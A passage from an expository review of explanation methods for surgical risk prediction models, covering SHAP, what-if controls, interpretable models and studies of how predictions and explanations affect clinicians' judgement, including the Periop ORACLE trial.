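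The choice of comparison group can change how serious a risk seems. Suppose Mr. Jones, the imaginary patient in the Florida sessions, has a 25% risk of a serious complication from his pancreatic surgery, and the average for that operation is 30%. This below-average risk is reassuring if he has already decided to have the operation. If he is still deciding, the 25% matters more, and so does his risk without surgery. For a minor operation, comparison with the average can make a small risk seem large. A patient with a 0.3% risk, when the average is 0.1%, has three times the usual risk, but it is still very low.

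Xue and colleagues compare each patient with the average patient who did not have the complication. For pulmonary embolism, which affects 0.5% of patients, that is almost the same as the average for everyone. Delirium affects more than half of the screened patients, so the comparison excludes them and leaves a group at lower risk. A patient with an ordinary risk of delirium would therefore look worse than average, and a surgeon who did not know how the developers chose the comparison group might start looking for a cause.

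## Explaining one patient's score

A surgeon who sees a high score usually wants to know why it is high. The doctors Davidson and colleagues interviewed liked that they could open a complication in the MySurgeryRisk prototype and see which data had contributed to its predicted risk, and they asked for more detail about those variables. They were most interested in things they could change before the operation, such as blood sugar control or smoking. Several said that without this information the tool would feel like another alert system.

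In St. Louis, anaesthesia staff told Fritz and colleagues that identifying preventable risk matters more than identifying unpreventable risk. After trying a mock-up, they also wanted advice on how to act on the estimate. Clinicians who reviewed displays for Abraham and colleagues likewise suggested adding modifiable risks and ways to reduce them.

A doctor who asks why a score is high may want to know how the model calculated it or what would lower the patient's risk. Software can describe the calculation fairly precisely, but even an accurate description can mislead a doctor about what to treat.

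### Dividing a score among its variables

SHAP is the most common way to explain a score based on a table of patient data. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted it from the Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing what a group of players earn together.

Suppose a model predicts a complication from age and kidney function alone, and its average prediction for all patients is 5%. Knowing only this patient's age, the expected prediction is 8%. Knowing only her kidney function, it is 12%. With both, the model predicts 20%. SHAP divides the 15 percentage points above the average between the two variables. Age adds 3 points if we learn it first but 8 if we already know her kidney function. SHAP averages the two orders, so it attributes 5.5 points to age and 9.5 to kidney function.

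| Order | Added by age | Added by kidney function |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 3 points (5% to 8%) | 12 points (8% to 20%) |
| Kidney function first | 8 points (12% to 20%) | 7 points (5% to 12%) |
| Average | 5.5 points | 9.5 points |

A screen would show a baseline of 5%, a bar of 5.5 points for age and a longer bar of 9.5 points for kidney function, which together make 20%. For any number of variables, the contribution φᵢ of variable i is:

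φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of variables, S is a set of variables that does not include i, and |S| is the number of variables in S. v(S) is the prediction we would expect if we knew only the variables in S. The second bracket is what variable i adds to that prediction once we know the variables in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i, and the sum runs over every S. With two variables, that share is always one half, so age gets ½ × 3 + ½ × 8 = 5.5 points.

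Lundberg and Lee show that only one way of dividing a prediction into contributions meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction, a missing variable must contribute nothing, and a variable's contribution must not fall if developers change the model so that the variable has a larger effect whatever the other values are. This is a good reason to prefer SHAP to an improvised method, but developers must still decide what the model should predict when a variable is unknown, and they can reasonably make different choices.

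Exact calculation also becomes impractical as variables are added. The 2026 version of MySurgeryRisk has 99 variables, so the formula includes more than 10²⁹ sets for each one. Software therefore samples some of these sets or uses shortcuts that work for a particular type of model.

### What the bars can hide

Many variables in a health record overlap. Suppose the developers give the model a second measure of kidney function, so closely related to the first that knowing one is as good as knowing both. The patient's score is still 20%, but SHAP now gives age 6.3 points and each kidney measure 4.3. Age now has the longest bar, although nothing about the patient has changed. A surgeon glancing at the chart might conclude that little of the risk can be treated.

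Developers can reduce this problem by combining related variables into one bar. *Towards interpretable, medically grounded, EMR-based risk prediction models* reports that Xue and colleagues translated the contributions of around 700 variables into clinical factors that physicians could interpret. In the example, the two kidney measures combined would again have the longest bar, at 8.7 points.

To simplify the calculation, developers often assume that the variables are independent. The software then fills in the unknown variables with values from other patients. It might pair this patient's poor result on one kidney test with someone else's excellent result on the other. No real patient has that combination, so the model's prediction for it is partly guesswork, but it still affects the bars.

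The units can also be misleading. Boosted-tree models usually calculate in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, and SHAP contributions often come in the same units. In log-odds, the contributions in the two-variable example are 0.55 for age and 1.00 for kidney function. A contribution of 1.00 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the same bar can represent an increase in risk from 5% to 12.5% for one patient and from 40% to 64% for another.

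The Israeli study of surgical infections reports that age adds 0.5 to 1 to older patients' scores, without stating the unit. The unit is almost certainly log-odds, because an increase of 50 to 100 percentage points would be implausible in a model that can count anyone above about 4% as high risk. A surgeon could easily read the figure as 0.5 to 1 percentage points, when in log-odds it would raise a 5% risk by 3 to 7.5 points.

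Published papers usually report a variable's average importance, which is different from its contribution to one patient's score. The Israeli researchers added up the size of each variable's contributions across all patients, ignoring whether they were positive or negative. Suppose a drug that suppresses the immune system adds 20 points to the scores of the 2% of patients who take it, while age raises or lowers everyone's score by about 3 points. The drug's average contribution is less than 1 point, so it ranks well below age, but it may be the main reason for a high score in a patient who takes it.

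Showing only the largest contributions to one patient's score can also leave out smaller ones that together outweigh them. The 2019 version of MySurgeryRisk, for example, listed only three of 285 variables for each complication.

Two explanation methods can also give different reasons for the same score. In *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models for heart surgery, Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues (2026) warn that this can make explanations unstable. Rahman and colleagues tested how much such disagreement bothers clinicians by showing 14 intensive care doctors and nurses two cases in which software had correctly predicted that a patient would deteriorate. For each case, two methods each listed three main factors. In one case, one method ranked the vital sign that later triggered the alarm first, while the other didn't list it. In the other case, both methods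 listed the vital sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

The disagreement did not trouble the clinicians much as long as the alert was right. That makes sense in intensive care, where they would examine the patient whichever list they saw. A surgeon planning an operation four weeks away has more reason to worry. If one method attributes the risk to poor nutrition and the other to kidney problems, the hospital's choice of software may determine whether the patient sees a dietitian or a kidney specialist.

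### Similar patients and reasons in words

The MySurgeryRisk prototype also showed the outcomes of similar past patients. One surgical resident imagined telling a patient what share of "people who are like you" had a complication. Past cases have the advantage of being real events, and doctors already reason from cases they remember.

It is difficult to find enough similar patients. If 6 of 20 similar patients had a complication, the observed rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. Matching on diabetes control as well as age and operation, for instance, makes the patients more alike but leaves fewer of them. The software's developers also decide what counts as similar, and a surgeon might choose differently.

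In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang (2025) surveyed 32 American clinicians, mostly nurses, about four ways of explaining a model's predictions. The model predicts death in hospital from notes written when a patient enters intensive care. Two methods highlighted influential words in the notes, one retrieved three similar patients, and one used the language model GPT-4 to write reasons in plain English.

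The clinicians liked being shown similar patients least for use in clinical work, although more of them said it increased their trust than said the same of the highlighted words. That trust may not have been justified, because the software retrieved only patients whose outcome matched the prediction. If the model predicted death, all three similar patients had died, even if the next 50 had survived. A fair display would choose patients by similarity alone and then show their outcomes.

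Fifteen clinicians preferred the written reasons, and none rated them hard to understand or unreasonable. Hou and Wang gave GPT-4 the patient's note and the predicted outcome, and asked for the top three reasons for and against the prediction. GPT-4 had no information about how the prediction model worked, so its reasons for the prediction, though plausible, may have nothing to do with how the model reached it. If the model had predicted death because of a quirk in the wording of the note, GPT-4 could still have written about the patient's age and heart disease. Asking for reasons against the prediction helps because it shows clinicians some grounds for doubt.

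Developers can write more faithful sentences by putting the SHAP contributions into words, such as "Poor kidney function adds 9.5 points." This is easier to read than a chart with unfamiliar axes, but it has the same problems with units and overlapping variables.

### "If he quits smoking… what will happen?"

The Florida doctor who asked this wanted a what-if control, which lets the user change an input and see the new score. Others imagined using one to decide whether to delay an operation, or to show patients what they could gain by preparing for it. *Gamification for Machine Learning in Surgical Patient Engagement* extends the idea by proposing a patient avatar that starts with the patient's own risk factors and faces challenges before and after surgery.

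A what-if control correctly shows what the model would predict for a patient with different data, but it does not show what would happen to this patient if he changed. For example, suppose heavy drinkers have a 30% risk of a complication, everyone else has a 10% risk, and smoking makes no difference. Suppose also that heavy drinking is more common among smokers.

| | Heavy drinkers | Others | Complications |
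|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 smokers | 500 | 500 | 200 (20%) |
| 1,000 non-smokers | 100 | 900 | 120 (12%) |

A model trained with data on smoking but not drinking will predict a 20% risk for smokers and 12% for non-smokers, and those predictions are well calibrated. SHAP will show that smoking raises the score. Changing "smoker" to "non-smoker" will lower the score by 8 percentage points, even though quitting smoking would not change the patient's risk in this example.

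Smoking is itself harmful, so a real difference between smokers and non-smokers would be due partly to smoking and partly to other things smokers have in common. Adding alcohol to the model would fix this example, but the records never contain every variable that matters. Adding variables can also hide a real effect. If smoking causes lung disease and lung disease causes pneumonia, smoking may contribute very little to the score in a model that includes lung disease, even though it led to the pneumonia.

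The Israeli infection model shows how a what-if control could mislead surgeons. Surgeons give antibiotics to prevent infection, but receiving them within about two hours before surgery raised a patient's predicted risk of infection, probably because patients who get them are having higher-risk operations. A surgeon who switched off "antibiotics" in a what-if control would therefore see the predicted risk fall. A microbiology test before surgery also raised the predicted risk, presumably because doctors order one when they suspect an infection.

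The study nevertheless suggests that surgeons could use the contributions to each patient's score to advise lifestyle changes, such as changing their body mass index. In the study's model, a high body mass index lowered the predicted risk, so a surgeon who followed the contributions would advise a thin patient to become obese. Surgeons would reject that advice because it contradicts what they already know, but they would have no such reason to reject a plausible treatment that the model favoured but that doesn't work.

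Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, found both reactions when they interviewed 15 German cardiovascular staff about a model that predicts worsening heart failure from seven blood measurements. One explanation was a table of what-if scenarios, each showing a small set of changes that would lower the predicted risk. Some changes involved NT-proBNP, a marker of strain on the heart, and an internist objected that doctors cannot influence it directly. A cardiologist worried that a scenario with higher haemoglobin might prompt someone to give an unnecessary transfusion. But another cardiologist said the table "shows which therapeutic paths we should pursue to lower the patient's risk".

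Readers can make the same mistake with SHAP bars. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* warns that SHAP contributions "should not be interpreted causally". The contributions don't even show how far the model's own prediction would fall if a result were missing or normal. In the two-variable example, kidney function contributes 9.5 points, but without her kidney result the patient's expected prediction drops by 12 points, from 20% to 8%. It would probably drop further if the result were normal.

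Another problem is that "non-smoker" mostly describes people who have not smoked for years. Mr. Jones, the imaginary patient with a growth in his pancreas, has smoked for 30 years and could stop for a few weeks at most before his operation. Waiting has its own risk, because the growth may progress. The useful comparison is between operating now and operating in, say, six weeks, with help to quit in the meantime.

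A randomised trial could make that comparison by assigning smokers either to prompt surgery or to a programme that helps them quit before a later operation. Researchers would count deaths and complications in both groups from the day of assignment, because counting from the operation would leave out anyone who became too ill to have it. Random assignment would make heavy drinkers about equally common in both groups, even if nobody had recorded their drinking. The surgeon has to decide whether to offer the programme, and the trial would measure the effect of that offer, including on people who kept smoking.

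Without a trial, researchers could compare past patients who quit with similar patients who did not. They would need to know when each patient quit and adjust for other differences, since people who manage to quit may also be better at taking their medication. This comparison would provide weaker evidence than a trial but much better evidence than a what-if control based on a predictive model.

A risk tool could then combine a patient's predicted risk with trial results. If Mr. Jones had a predicted risk of 25% and the programme had reduced complications by a fifth in trials, the screen could show that the programme would lower his risk to about 20%. This assumes that the programme works about as well for patients like him as for those in the trials, which a doctor can judge. The prediction model would supply only the 25%. This display would also be closer to what the clinicians in St. Louis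 asked for, because it would name a treatment as well as a risk factor.

### How well clinicians read explanations

Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) report the best result, in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*. They showed 30 clinicians, half of them nurses, a sepsis diagnostic tool's display both with and without SHAP values. Each clinician completed eight assessments based on real patients, and together they interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of the 240 (98%). All 30 preferred the display with SHAP values, and in every assessment they reported a better understanding of how the algorithm had produced its result.

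This is strong evidence that clinicians can read a well-designed SHAP display, but weaker evidence that they know what to do with one. A doctor can see that low albumin raised a score by three points and still wrongly conclude that an albumin infusion would lower the risk. The tool used a version called interventional SHAP, and the name could encourage that mistake, since "interventional" refers to changing the model's inputs rather than treating the patient.

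The German staff had more trouble at first. Several found the labels and units on the SHAP chart unclear, and one cardiologist did not know what a SHAP value was, but a brief explanation solved the problem. The what-if table was harder to read, and six of the 15 mistook its three scenarios for measurements of the same patient over time. In practice, this would be a serious mistake, because a doctor would believe that the patient was already improving.

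Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first, mainly because they could take in the coloured bars quickly. The third option was a rule based on two blood measurements, which placed the patient in a risk band from 67% to 100%. Ten participants thought it too simple or said it added little to what they knew, but two ranked it first. Haas and colleagues showed only one example of each method, so the rankings may partly reflect how good those examples were.

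Clinicians may also struggle to interpret the score itself. In *Performance and usability testing of an automated tool*, the study of software for detecting artery disease, 6 of 12 clinicians had difficulty interpreting the prediction. One asked whether screening should start at 75%, a question that a chart of what contributed to the score would not have answered.

High ratings of an explanation are less informative than tests of whether clinicians understand it. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* reports that five clinicians at one hospital gave SHAP explanations average ratings of 3.6 to 4.6, and sensibly treats this result as preliminary. It also cautions that the ranking of variables could change with a different sample of patients. Clinicians could not tell this from a single chart, even if they understood the chart well.

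How much explanation clinicians want depends on the case and on their experience. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' study thought explanations would help junior staff most, and that everyone would need them less as they became familiar with a tool. They had little use for factors they already knew about. One nurse pointed out that staff understand that a longer stay brings more complications, and preferred to see changes in the patient's vital signs.

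In *Designing explainable AI to improve human-AI team performance*, Subramanian, Canfield and Shank (2024) combined workshops on kidney transplants with a review of 87 articles. They concluded that experts such as surgeons want little or no explanation for easy cases, but that almost everyone wants the option of more detail for hard ones. Eight of the German staff similarly wanted a combination of methods. One suggested showing the SHAP chart by default, with the what-if table a click away. This seems a good arrangement for the chart, but it would not make the what-if table any safer, because doctors would open it mainly for difficult patients, when they are most tempted to look for something to treat.

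### Models that need no separate explanation

Another approach is to build a model simple enough for a doctor to follow directly. The best-known surgical example is POTTER, a calculator for emergency operations that its developers built from the records of about 400,000 patients. It predicts death and 18 specific complications with a decision tree, which sorts patients through a series of questions. *Predictive Models for Necrotizing Soft Tissue Infections* explains that each answer determines the next question. For example, the next question might be about albumin if the patient is over 65, and about blood pressure otherwise. Doctors can use POTTER on a phone and, in principle, trace exactly how it reached its estimate.

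According to the Israeli study, POTTER is too big to grasp in practice, with hundreds of decision points and paths that can be dozens of questions long. *A novel risk classification system for 30-day mortality in children undergoing surgery* reports a much smaller tree, which worked best at only three branches deep, and groups its results into five levels of risk, from under 1% to 38.6%. Anyone can follow three questions, but all the children in a group get the same estimate, however much they differ in other ways.

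Points scores and additive models are also readable. An additive model gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results, so a doctor can see exactly what a creatinine of 2.4 contributes. The original MySurgeryRisk was an additive model, but its 285 variables made it hard to follow, and its developers later switched to boosted trees. A short list of variables doesn't guarantee readability either. The Israeli researchers cut their models to between 8 and 15 variables, but the models were still boosted trees, so explaining them required SHAP.

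The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known advocate of using readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features* cites her argument with approval, although it uses SHAP to explain its own model. Lundberg and Lee concede part of the argument, writing that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, but that a complex model requires a simpler approximation. A surgeon who disagrees with a readable model's score can find the exact step that seems wrong, whereas an approximation leaves some doubt about whether the model or the explanation is at fault.

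Readable models seem to predict only slightly less well than complex ones on the kind of data that surgical tools mostly use, although weaker prediction is the usual objection to them. Magouliotis and colleagues describe a comparison based on 227,087 heart operations in the United Kingdom, in which the best machine-learning models had an AUROC of about 0.83 for death in hospital, compared with about 0.82 for EuroSCORE II, an established score based on logistic regression. The machine-learning models were no better calibrated. In another of the six studies they tabulate, logistic regression ranked patients better than any of the more complex models. *Improved Interpretability Without Performance Reduction in a Sepsis Prediction Risk Score* (2025) describes turning a regression model for sepsis into a simple points score, according to its title without reducing performance.

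Complex models have a clearer advantage with data such as scans, continuous monitor readings and free text, which regression handles poorly. A tool that updates a patient's risk during surgery from second-by-second blood pressure may well need such a model. Even with ordinary records, POTTER's type of tree predicted less accurately than a random forest, a black-box model that combines many trees. The German staff's reaction to the two-variable rule also suggests that doctors may reject an explanation that leaves out too much of what they consider important, though that rule explained a black box and was not itself a readable model.

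Readable models are no better at answering causal questions. An additive model built from the Israeli data would show a curve on which obesity appears to protect patients from infection. But the developers would see that curve before anyone used the model, and could ask the surgeons whether it made sense. SHAP revealed the same oddity in a black-box model, but an additive model shows each variable's effect on the prediction directly.

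Developers of a tool that uses ordinary records before surgery should therefore have to show that a black-box model is worth the loss of readability. They can fit a black-box model and a readable one to the same patients and publish the difference in ranking and calibration. The Florida group already has data on 358,216 operations that it could use for this comparison. A gain of 0.01 in AUROC would be a poor reason to give surgeons a model they can understand only through an approximation, but a model with a gain of 0.05 might identify enough additional high-risk patients to justify its use.

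## Whether explanations and predictions change clinicians' judgement

Clinicians may ask for an explanation, understand it and like it but still not change their risk estimates, and any changes they do make may not improve accuracy. To measure these effects, researchers record clinicians' estimates before and after they see a tool's output, or show the output to only some clinicians. So far, explanations have raised trust more consistently than they have changed estimates. There is little evidence that explanations or predictions make clinicians better at judging surgical risk.

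### How far advice moves an estimate

Weight of advice measures how far someone moves towards a piece of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a surgeon puts a patient's risk of kidney injury at 10%, sees an AI prediction of 30%, and revises the estimate to 15%. The estimate has moved 5 of the 20 percentage points towards the prediction, so the weight of advice is 0.25. The weight would be 0 if the surgeon stayed at 10% and 1 if the surgeon adopted the 30%.

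The measure is undefined when the clinician agreed with the tool from the start. It is negative when the clinician moves away from the advice, but researchers often count such cases as 0, which hides the tool's adverse effect. Averages can also mislead, because an average of 0.5 could mean that every clinician moved halfway towards the tool's answer, or that half ignored it and the other half adopted it.

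Weight of advice also does not measure whether the advice was right. A surgeon who raises a risk estimate from 10% to 15% after seeing a prediction of 30% scores 0.25, whether the prediction was sound or was based on another patient's creatinine result.

### Ordering blood before surgery

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) describes an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had all prescribed blood products before operations. For each patient, they made a decision, received advice from a decision-support tool, and decided again. Each clinician saw the advice in three formats, in an order that varied between participants, with six short patient descriptions per format. One format showed only the tool's result, another added a SHAP chart, and the third added a clinical interpretation to the chart.

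| Measure | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, all 63 clinicians | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Trust score, all 63 clinicians | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Trust score, surgical departments | 25.05 | 28.95 | 30.90 |
| Usability score out of 100, all 63 clinicians | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

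The weights and trust scores for all 63 clinicians are approximate because they combine the published averages for faculty, fellows and residents. On these estimates, adding the clinical interpretation increased acceptance about as much as adding the SHAP chart had. Developers who provide only the chart may therefore miss about half of the possible increase in acceptance.

In surgical departments, trust rose by almost six points, but the change in weight of advice from 0.48 to 0.58 was not statistically significant (P = 0.670). Weight of advice rose from 0.53 to 0.79 in medical departments and from 0.43 to 0.83 in emergency departments. Surgeons may have come to trust the tool more without relying on it more, but the non-significant result does not establish this.

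The groups are too small to support that conclusion. The published averages imply that 20 participants worked in surgical departments, 24 in medical, 14 in emergency and 5 elsewhere. Surgical participants varied widely in how much weight they gave the advice, so a rise of 0.10 among 20 people is compatible with no real change, or with one as large as the 0.26 in medical departments. A significant result in one department and a non-significant result in another also don't show that the departments differ.

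Faculty gave the bare result a weight of 0.34, against 0.51 for residents, but both groups gave it 0.73 when it came with the full explanation. This suggests that explanations may do more to persuade senior doctors, although only about 11 of the participants were faculty. The intensive care staff whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed, however, thought that explanations would help junior colleagues most.

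The experiment measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, but not whether the final decisions were right. If a patient needs two units of blood and the surgeon would have ordered two, but the tool recommends four, a more persuasive explanation makes the surgeon more likely to order too much. The results are good evidence that a clinical interpretation makes advice more persuasive, but they would justify routinely including one only if the tool's advice is usually better than the clinician's first decision.

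### Trust without reliance

Earlier researchers mostly asked clinicians for their opinions. In 2020, Diprose and colleagues published a survey of 170 physicians about a hypothetical risk calculator. According to *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, physicians' understanding and trust were strongly associated with explainability, and 88% preferred explainable AI. Diprose and colleagues did not ask whether physicians would accept a less accurate calculator in exchange for an explanation. Few people would turn down an explanation if they gave up nothing for it, so the 88% figure is weak evidence of how much explanations matter to physicians.

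In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (2023), Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues asked 32 anaesthetists and intensive care doctors at the Medical University of Vienna to read the records of 59 critically ill patients and estimate each one's chance of surviving with intensive care. The doctors then saw a computer's estimate and estimated the patient's chance again. The researchers told the doctors that two AI systems were available, one of which explained its estimates. In fact, both showed the same predetermined number for each patient, and the values in the explanation were random.

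The median weight of advice was 0.35 without the explanation and 0.31 with it, which was not a significant difference. When the researchers later asked the physicians how much they had trusted each system, those who remembered gave a median rating of 4 out of 10 to the system without the explanation and 7 to the one with it. The explanation had apparently increased their trust even though it contained no information. However, the physicians gave these ratings at least seven months after the experiment, so the ratings may reflect a general belief that explanations are good more than the trust they felt at the time.

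The explanation was meaningless, so the physicians were right not to give the advice more weight. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about real explanations, which might have persuaded them. Some physicians questioned the factors on the chart, which Laxar and colleagues suggest may have made them more sceptical of the advice.

The advice influenced the physicians' survival estimates, with or without an explanation. They kept their original estimate in 30% of cases and typically moved halfway towards the advice in the rest. The median shift was only 4 percentage points, but that could affect the admission decision for a borderline patient. Each extra point of estimated survival multiplied the odds that a physician would admit the patient to intensive care by 1.16, so 4 more points would raise an even chance of admission to about 64%.

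Clinicians may know roughly how much they follow a tool without knowing whether its explanations are the reason. The Vienna physicians' ratings of the software's influence correlated fairly well with their measured weight of advice, at 0.81. But Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment by Nagendran and colleagues that found no correlation between how useful people said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced them.

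### When the tool is wrong

Following a tool more often helps only if the tool is right more often than the clinician when they disagree. If a surgeon and a tool disagree about 100 patients on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient will need intensive care, one of them must be right about each patient. The table shows how many final answers would be correct for three ways of using the tool.

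| What the surgeon does | Tool right in 70 of the 100 | Tool right in 40 of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts half of all advice | 50 | 50 |
| Accepts three-quarters of all advice | 60 | 45 |
| Accepts 80% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice | 80 | 80 |

An explanation that only makes surgeons more compliant helps with the better tool but does harm with the worse one, whereas an explanation that helps them tell right advice from wrong is useful with both. With the better tool, surgeons who can tell the difference accept only 62% of the advice, so researchers who measured acceptance alone would rank that explanation below one that produced 75% compliance. Researchers need to include some wrong advice in the experiment to distinguish the two kinds of explanation.

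Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, asked 23 health professionals whether to admit or discharge ten imaginary cancer patients with Covid-19. A tool called CORONET, which predicts how severe the infection will become, gave a recommendation for each patient. For the first five patients, participants saw only a score and the recommendation. For the other five, they also saw how the patient compared with past patients and which variables had contributed to the score.

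Each set included one patient whom the tool wrongly recommended sending home. One of these patients, Daniel, needed admission because his kidneys were failing after chemotherapy, which CORONET does not take into account. Fifteen of the 23 participants (65%) followed the wrong advice about Daniel. With the explanation, 11 (48%) followed the wrong advice about the other patient. When the tool was right, about 88% of decisions were correct.

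These figures suggest that participants relied on the tool too much, and perhaps that the explanation helped slightly. The evidence that the explanation helped is poor, because the difference is four people, the two patients had different problems, and the explained cases always came last. No one judged the patients without the tool, so some participants might have sent Daniel home anyway. Nine of the 23 spent less than six minutes on all ten patients, much less than most doctors would want for ten admission decisions.

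Wysocki and colleagues also timed the decisions. Participants who agreed with the tool took a median of 48 seconds without an explanation and 38 seconds with one. Those who disagreed took 61 seconds without one and 84 with one, though this difference was not significant. The researchers see a risk of confirmation bias, in which people accept an explanation quickly because it supports what they already think. Practice could also explain why agreement was faster, but not why disagreement took longer.

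The explanation of the score was badly suited to revealing this mistake because it divided the score among the variables that CORONET uses, so it could not show that the tool ignores complications of chemotherapy. A sentence on the screen saying so would have been more useful. Similarly, a chart of what contributed to a surgical risk score will not show that the training cohort included only people whom surgeons had accepted for an operation.

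A more recent experiment tested explanations written by language models. Participants diagnosed disease from images with help from AI that was sometimes wrong. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that these explanations made people more confident even when the AI was wrong, that people often found vague reasons more convincing, and that clinicians did best when they saw the prediction alone. Digital Health Insights, apparently describing the same experiment, reports that the difference in physicians' accuracy was not significant, and that explanations made physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

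That second result is a benefit, because a doctor who knows when to be unsure can order another test or ask a colleague. But vague reasons are persuasive, which is worrying for surgical tools. In Hou and Wang's survey, the written reasons that clinicians liked best came from a language model that had no information about how the prediction model worked.

People also relied more on the AI when they saw an explanation before forming their own view. Asking clinicians to commit to an estimate first, as the Vienna and blood-ordering experiments did, may therefore reduce over-reliance. But it could also make them reluctant to change their minds when the tool is right. Two studies of MySurgeryRisk that asked for clinicians' estimates first had mixed results.

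### Two tests of MySurgeryRisk

Brennan, Puri and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Clinical Judgment with MySurgeryRisk Algorithm for Preoperative Risk Assessment*, recruited 20 doctors from surgical intensive care units at the University of Florida. Each doctor read 8 to 10 summaries of past patients, from a pool of 150, and estimated the risk of six outcomes. The doctors then saw the algorithm's scores and the variables that had contributed most to them, and estimated the risks again.

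The doctors' first estimates had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.69, compared with 0.64 to 0.85 for the algorithm. The algorithm was significantly better for every outcome except cardiovascular complications. After seeing its predictions, most doctors raised their estimates for patients who later had a complication and lowered them for those who did not.

Brennan and colleagues conclude that the algorithm significantly improved the doctors' risk assessment, but the result depends on the measure. Net reclassification improvement counts the patients whom doctors moved into the correct risk category, minus those they moved into the wrong one. It improved significantly for kidney injury (12.4%) and for long stays in intensive care (16%). AUROC rose by 2% to 5% for every outcome except death, but the only significant rise was for cardiovascular complications, where the algorithm had no clear advantage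 over the doctors. If the doctors had learned from the algorithm, the two measures would probably have improved for the same complications.

Reclassification can also exaggerate small changes. With a cutoff of 35%, a doctor who moves from 34% to 36% for a patient who later has a kidney injury counts as having improved, while one who moves from 40% to 80% does not. The study had no comparison group, and some doctors might have improved just by looking at the same patient a second time.

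For six of the eight complications in the 2022 study by Ren and colleagues, the surgeons' AUROCs were the same to two decimal places before and after they saw the model's predictions. The AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.76 for neurological complications and from 0.78 to 0.77 for kidney injury, but neither change was significant. The surgeons seem to have hardly revised their estimates, even for blood clots, which the model predicted far better than they did.

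The two studies' results may differ because of what the doctors already knew about the patients. The intensive care doctors judged patients they had never met from written summaries, while the surgeons used an app that listed their own operating room cases. If those were the patients they assessed, the surgeons had probably met most of them. Their AUROC for wound complications and long intensive care stays was already 0.92, which left little room for improvement. Ren and colleagues say that their platform is unlikely to help experienced surgeons who already predict complications accurately. But these surgeons did not predict clots accurately, and the platform did not help them with clots either.

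Chance may also have played a part. If clots were as common in the 100 cases as in the study's validation group (5.6%), only five or six patients had one. A surgeon might also reasonably keep their own estimate when an app has no track record. Neither study can show whether doctors would have become more accurate with longer use.

### A randomised trial in St. Louis

Periop ORACLE, a trial at Barnes-Jewish Hospital, provides much stronger evidence. *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports its results for 5,071 patients, whom 89 anaesthetists and nurse anaesthetists assessed from a telemedicine unit. The clinicians reviewed each patient's records early in the operation, then rated the risk of death within 30 days and of kidney injury within seven days, using a five-point scale from very low to very high. Software randomly selected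 the patients for whom clinicians saw the machine-learning predictions before giving their ratings.

The *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* describes a screen that showed clinicians an explanation alongside the predictions. It gave each risk as a percentage and listed the variables that contributed most, with their SHAP values. Clinicians could also open a fact sheet showing how well each model ranked patients and how well calibrated it was. The team designed the screen after focus groups with the unit's clinicians, and left out confidence intervals because most participants said these would be overwhelming. The display therefore met several requests that clinicians make in interviews.

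| | Without predictions | With predictions | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model on death | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.13 (0.10 to 0.17) |
| Agreement with the model on kidney injury | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.25 (0.21 to 0.29) |
| AUROC for death | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.013 (−0.070 to 0.097) |
| AUROC for kidney injury | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.046 (−0.003 to 0.091) |

The agreement figures are weighted kappas. A weighted kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, and it counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Clinicians clearly shifted their judgements towards the predictions they saw, but the trial did not establish that those judgements became more accurate.

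Agreement with the model can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose clinicians tend to rate everyone's risk one step higher than the model does. If the predictions lead them to lower every rating by one step, agreement will increase, but they will still rank the patients in the same order, so their AUROC will not change. Their ratings may have become better calibrated, which would be useful, but the trial's main measure would not show it.

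Clinicians in the assisted group always saw an explanation with the prediction, so the trial could not measure the effect of the explanation separately. The software randomised patients, not clinicians, so the same clinician could review one patient with predictions and the next without. Clinicians may have learned from the model and applied this to patients whose predictions they could not see. This would have made the two groups more alike and any benefit harder to detect.

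The evidence here depends heavily on one trial, Periop ORACLE, because there are few others. *Application of AI Models for Preventing Surgical Complications*, which covers research published up to January 2025, includes eight randomised trials. Seven tested a system that warns of low blood pressure during surgery, and only Periop ORACLE tested predictions of complications.

### Why the predictions did not clearly help

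The most likely reason for the null result for death is that too few patients died. There were 98 deaths, or about 49 in each group if they were evenly split. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.07 was the smallest AUROC difference that would matter clinically. The interval runs from −0.070 to 0.097, so the predictions could have improved AUROC by more than that or reduced it by about as much.

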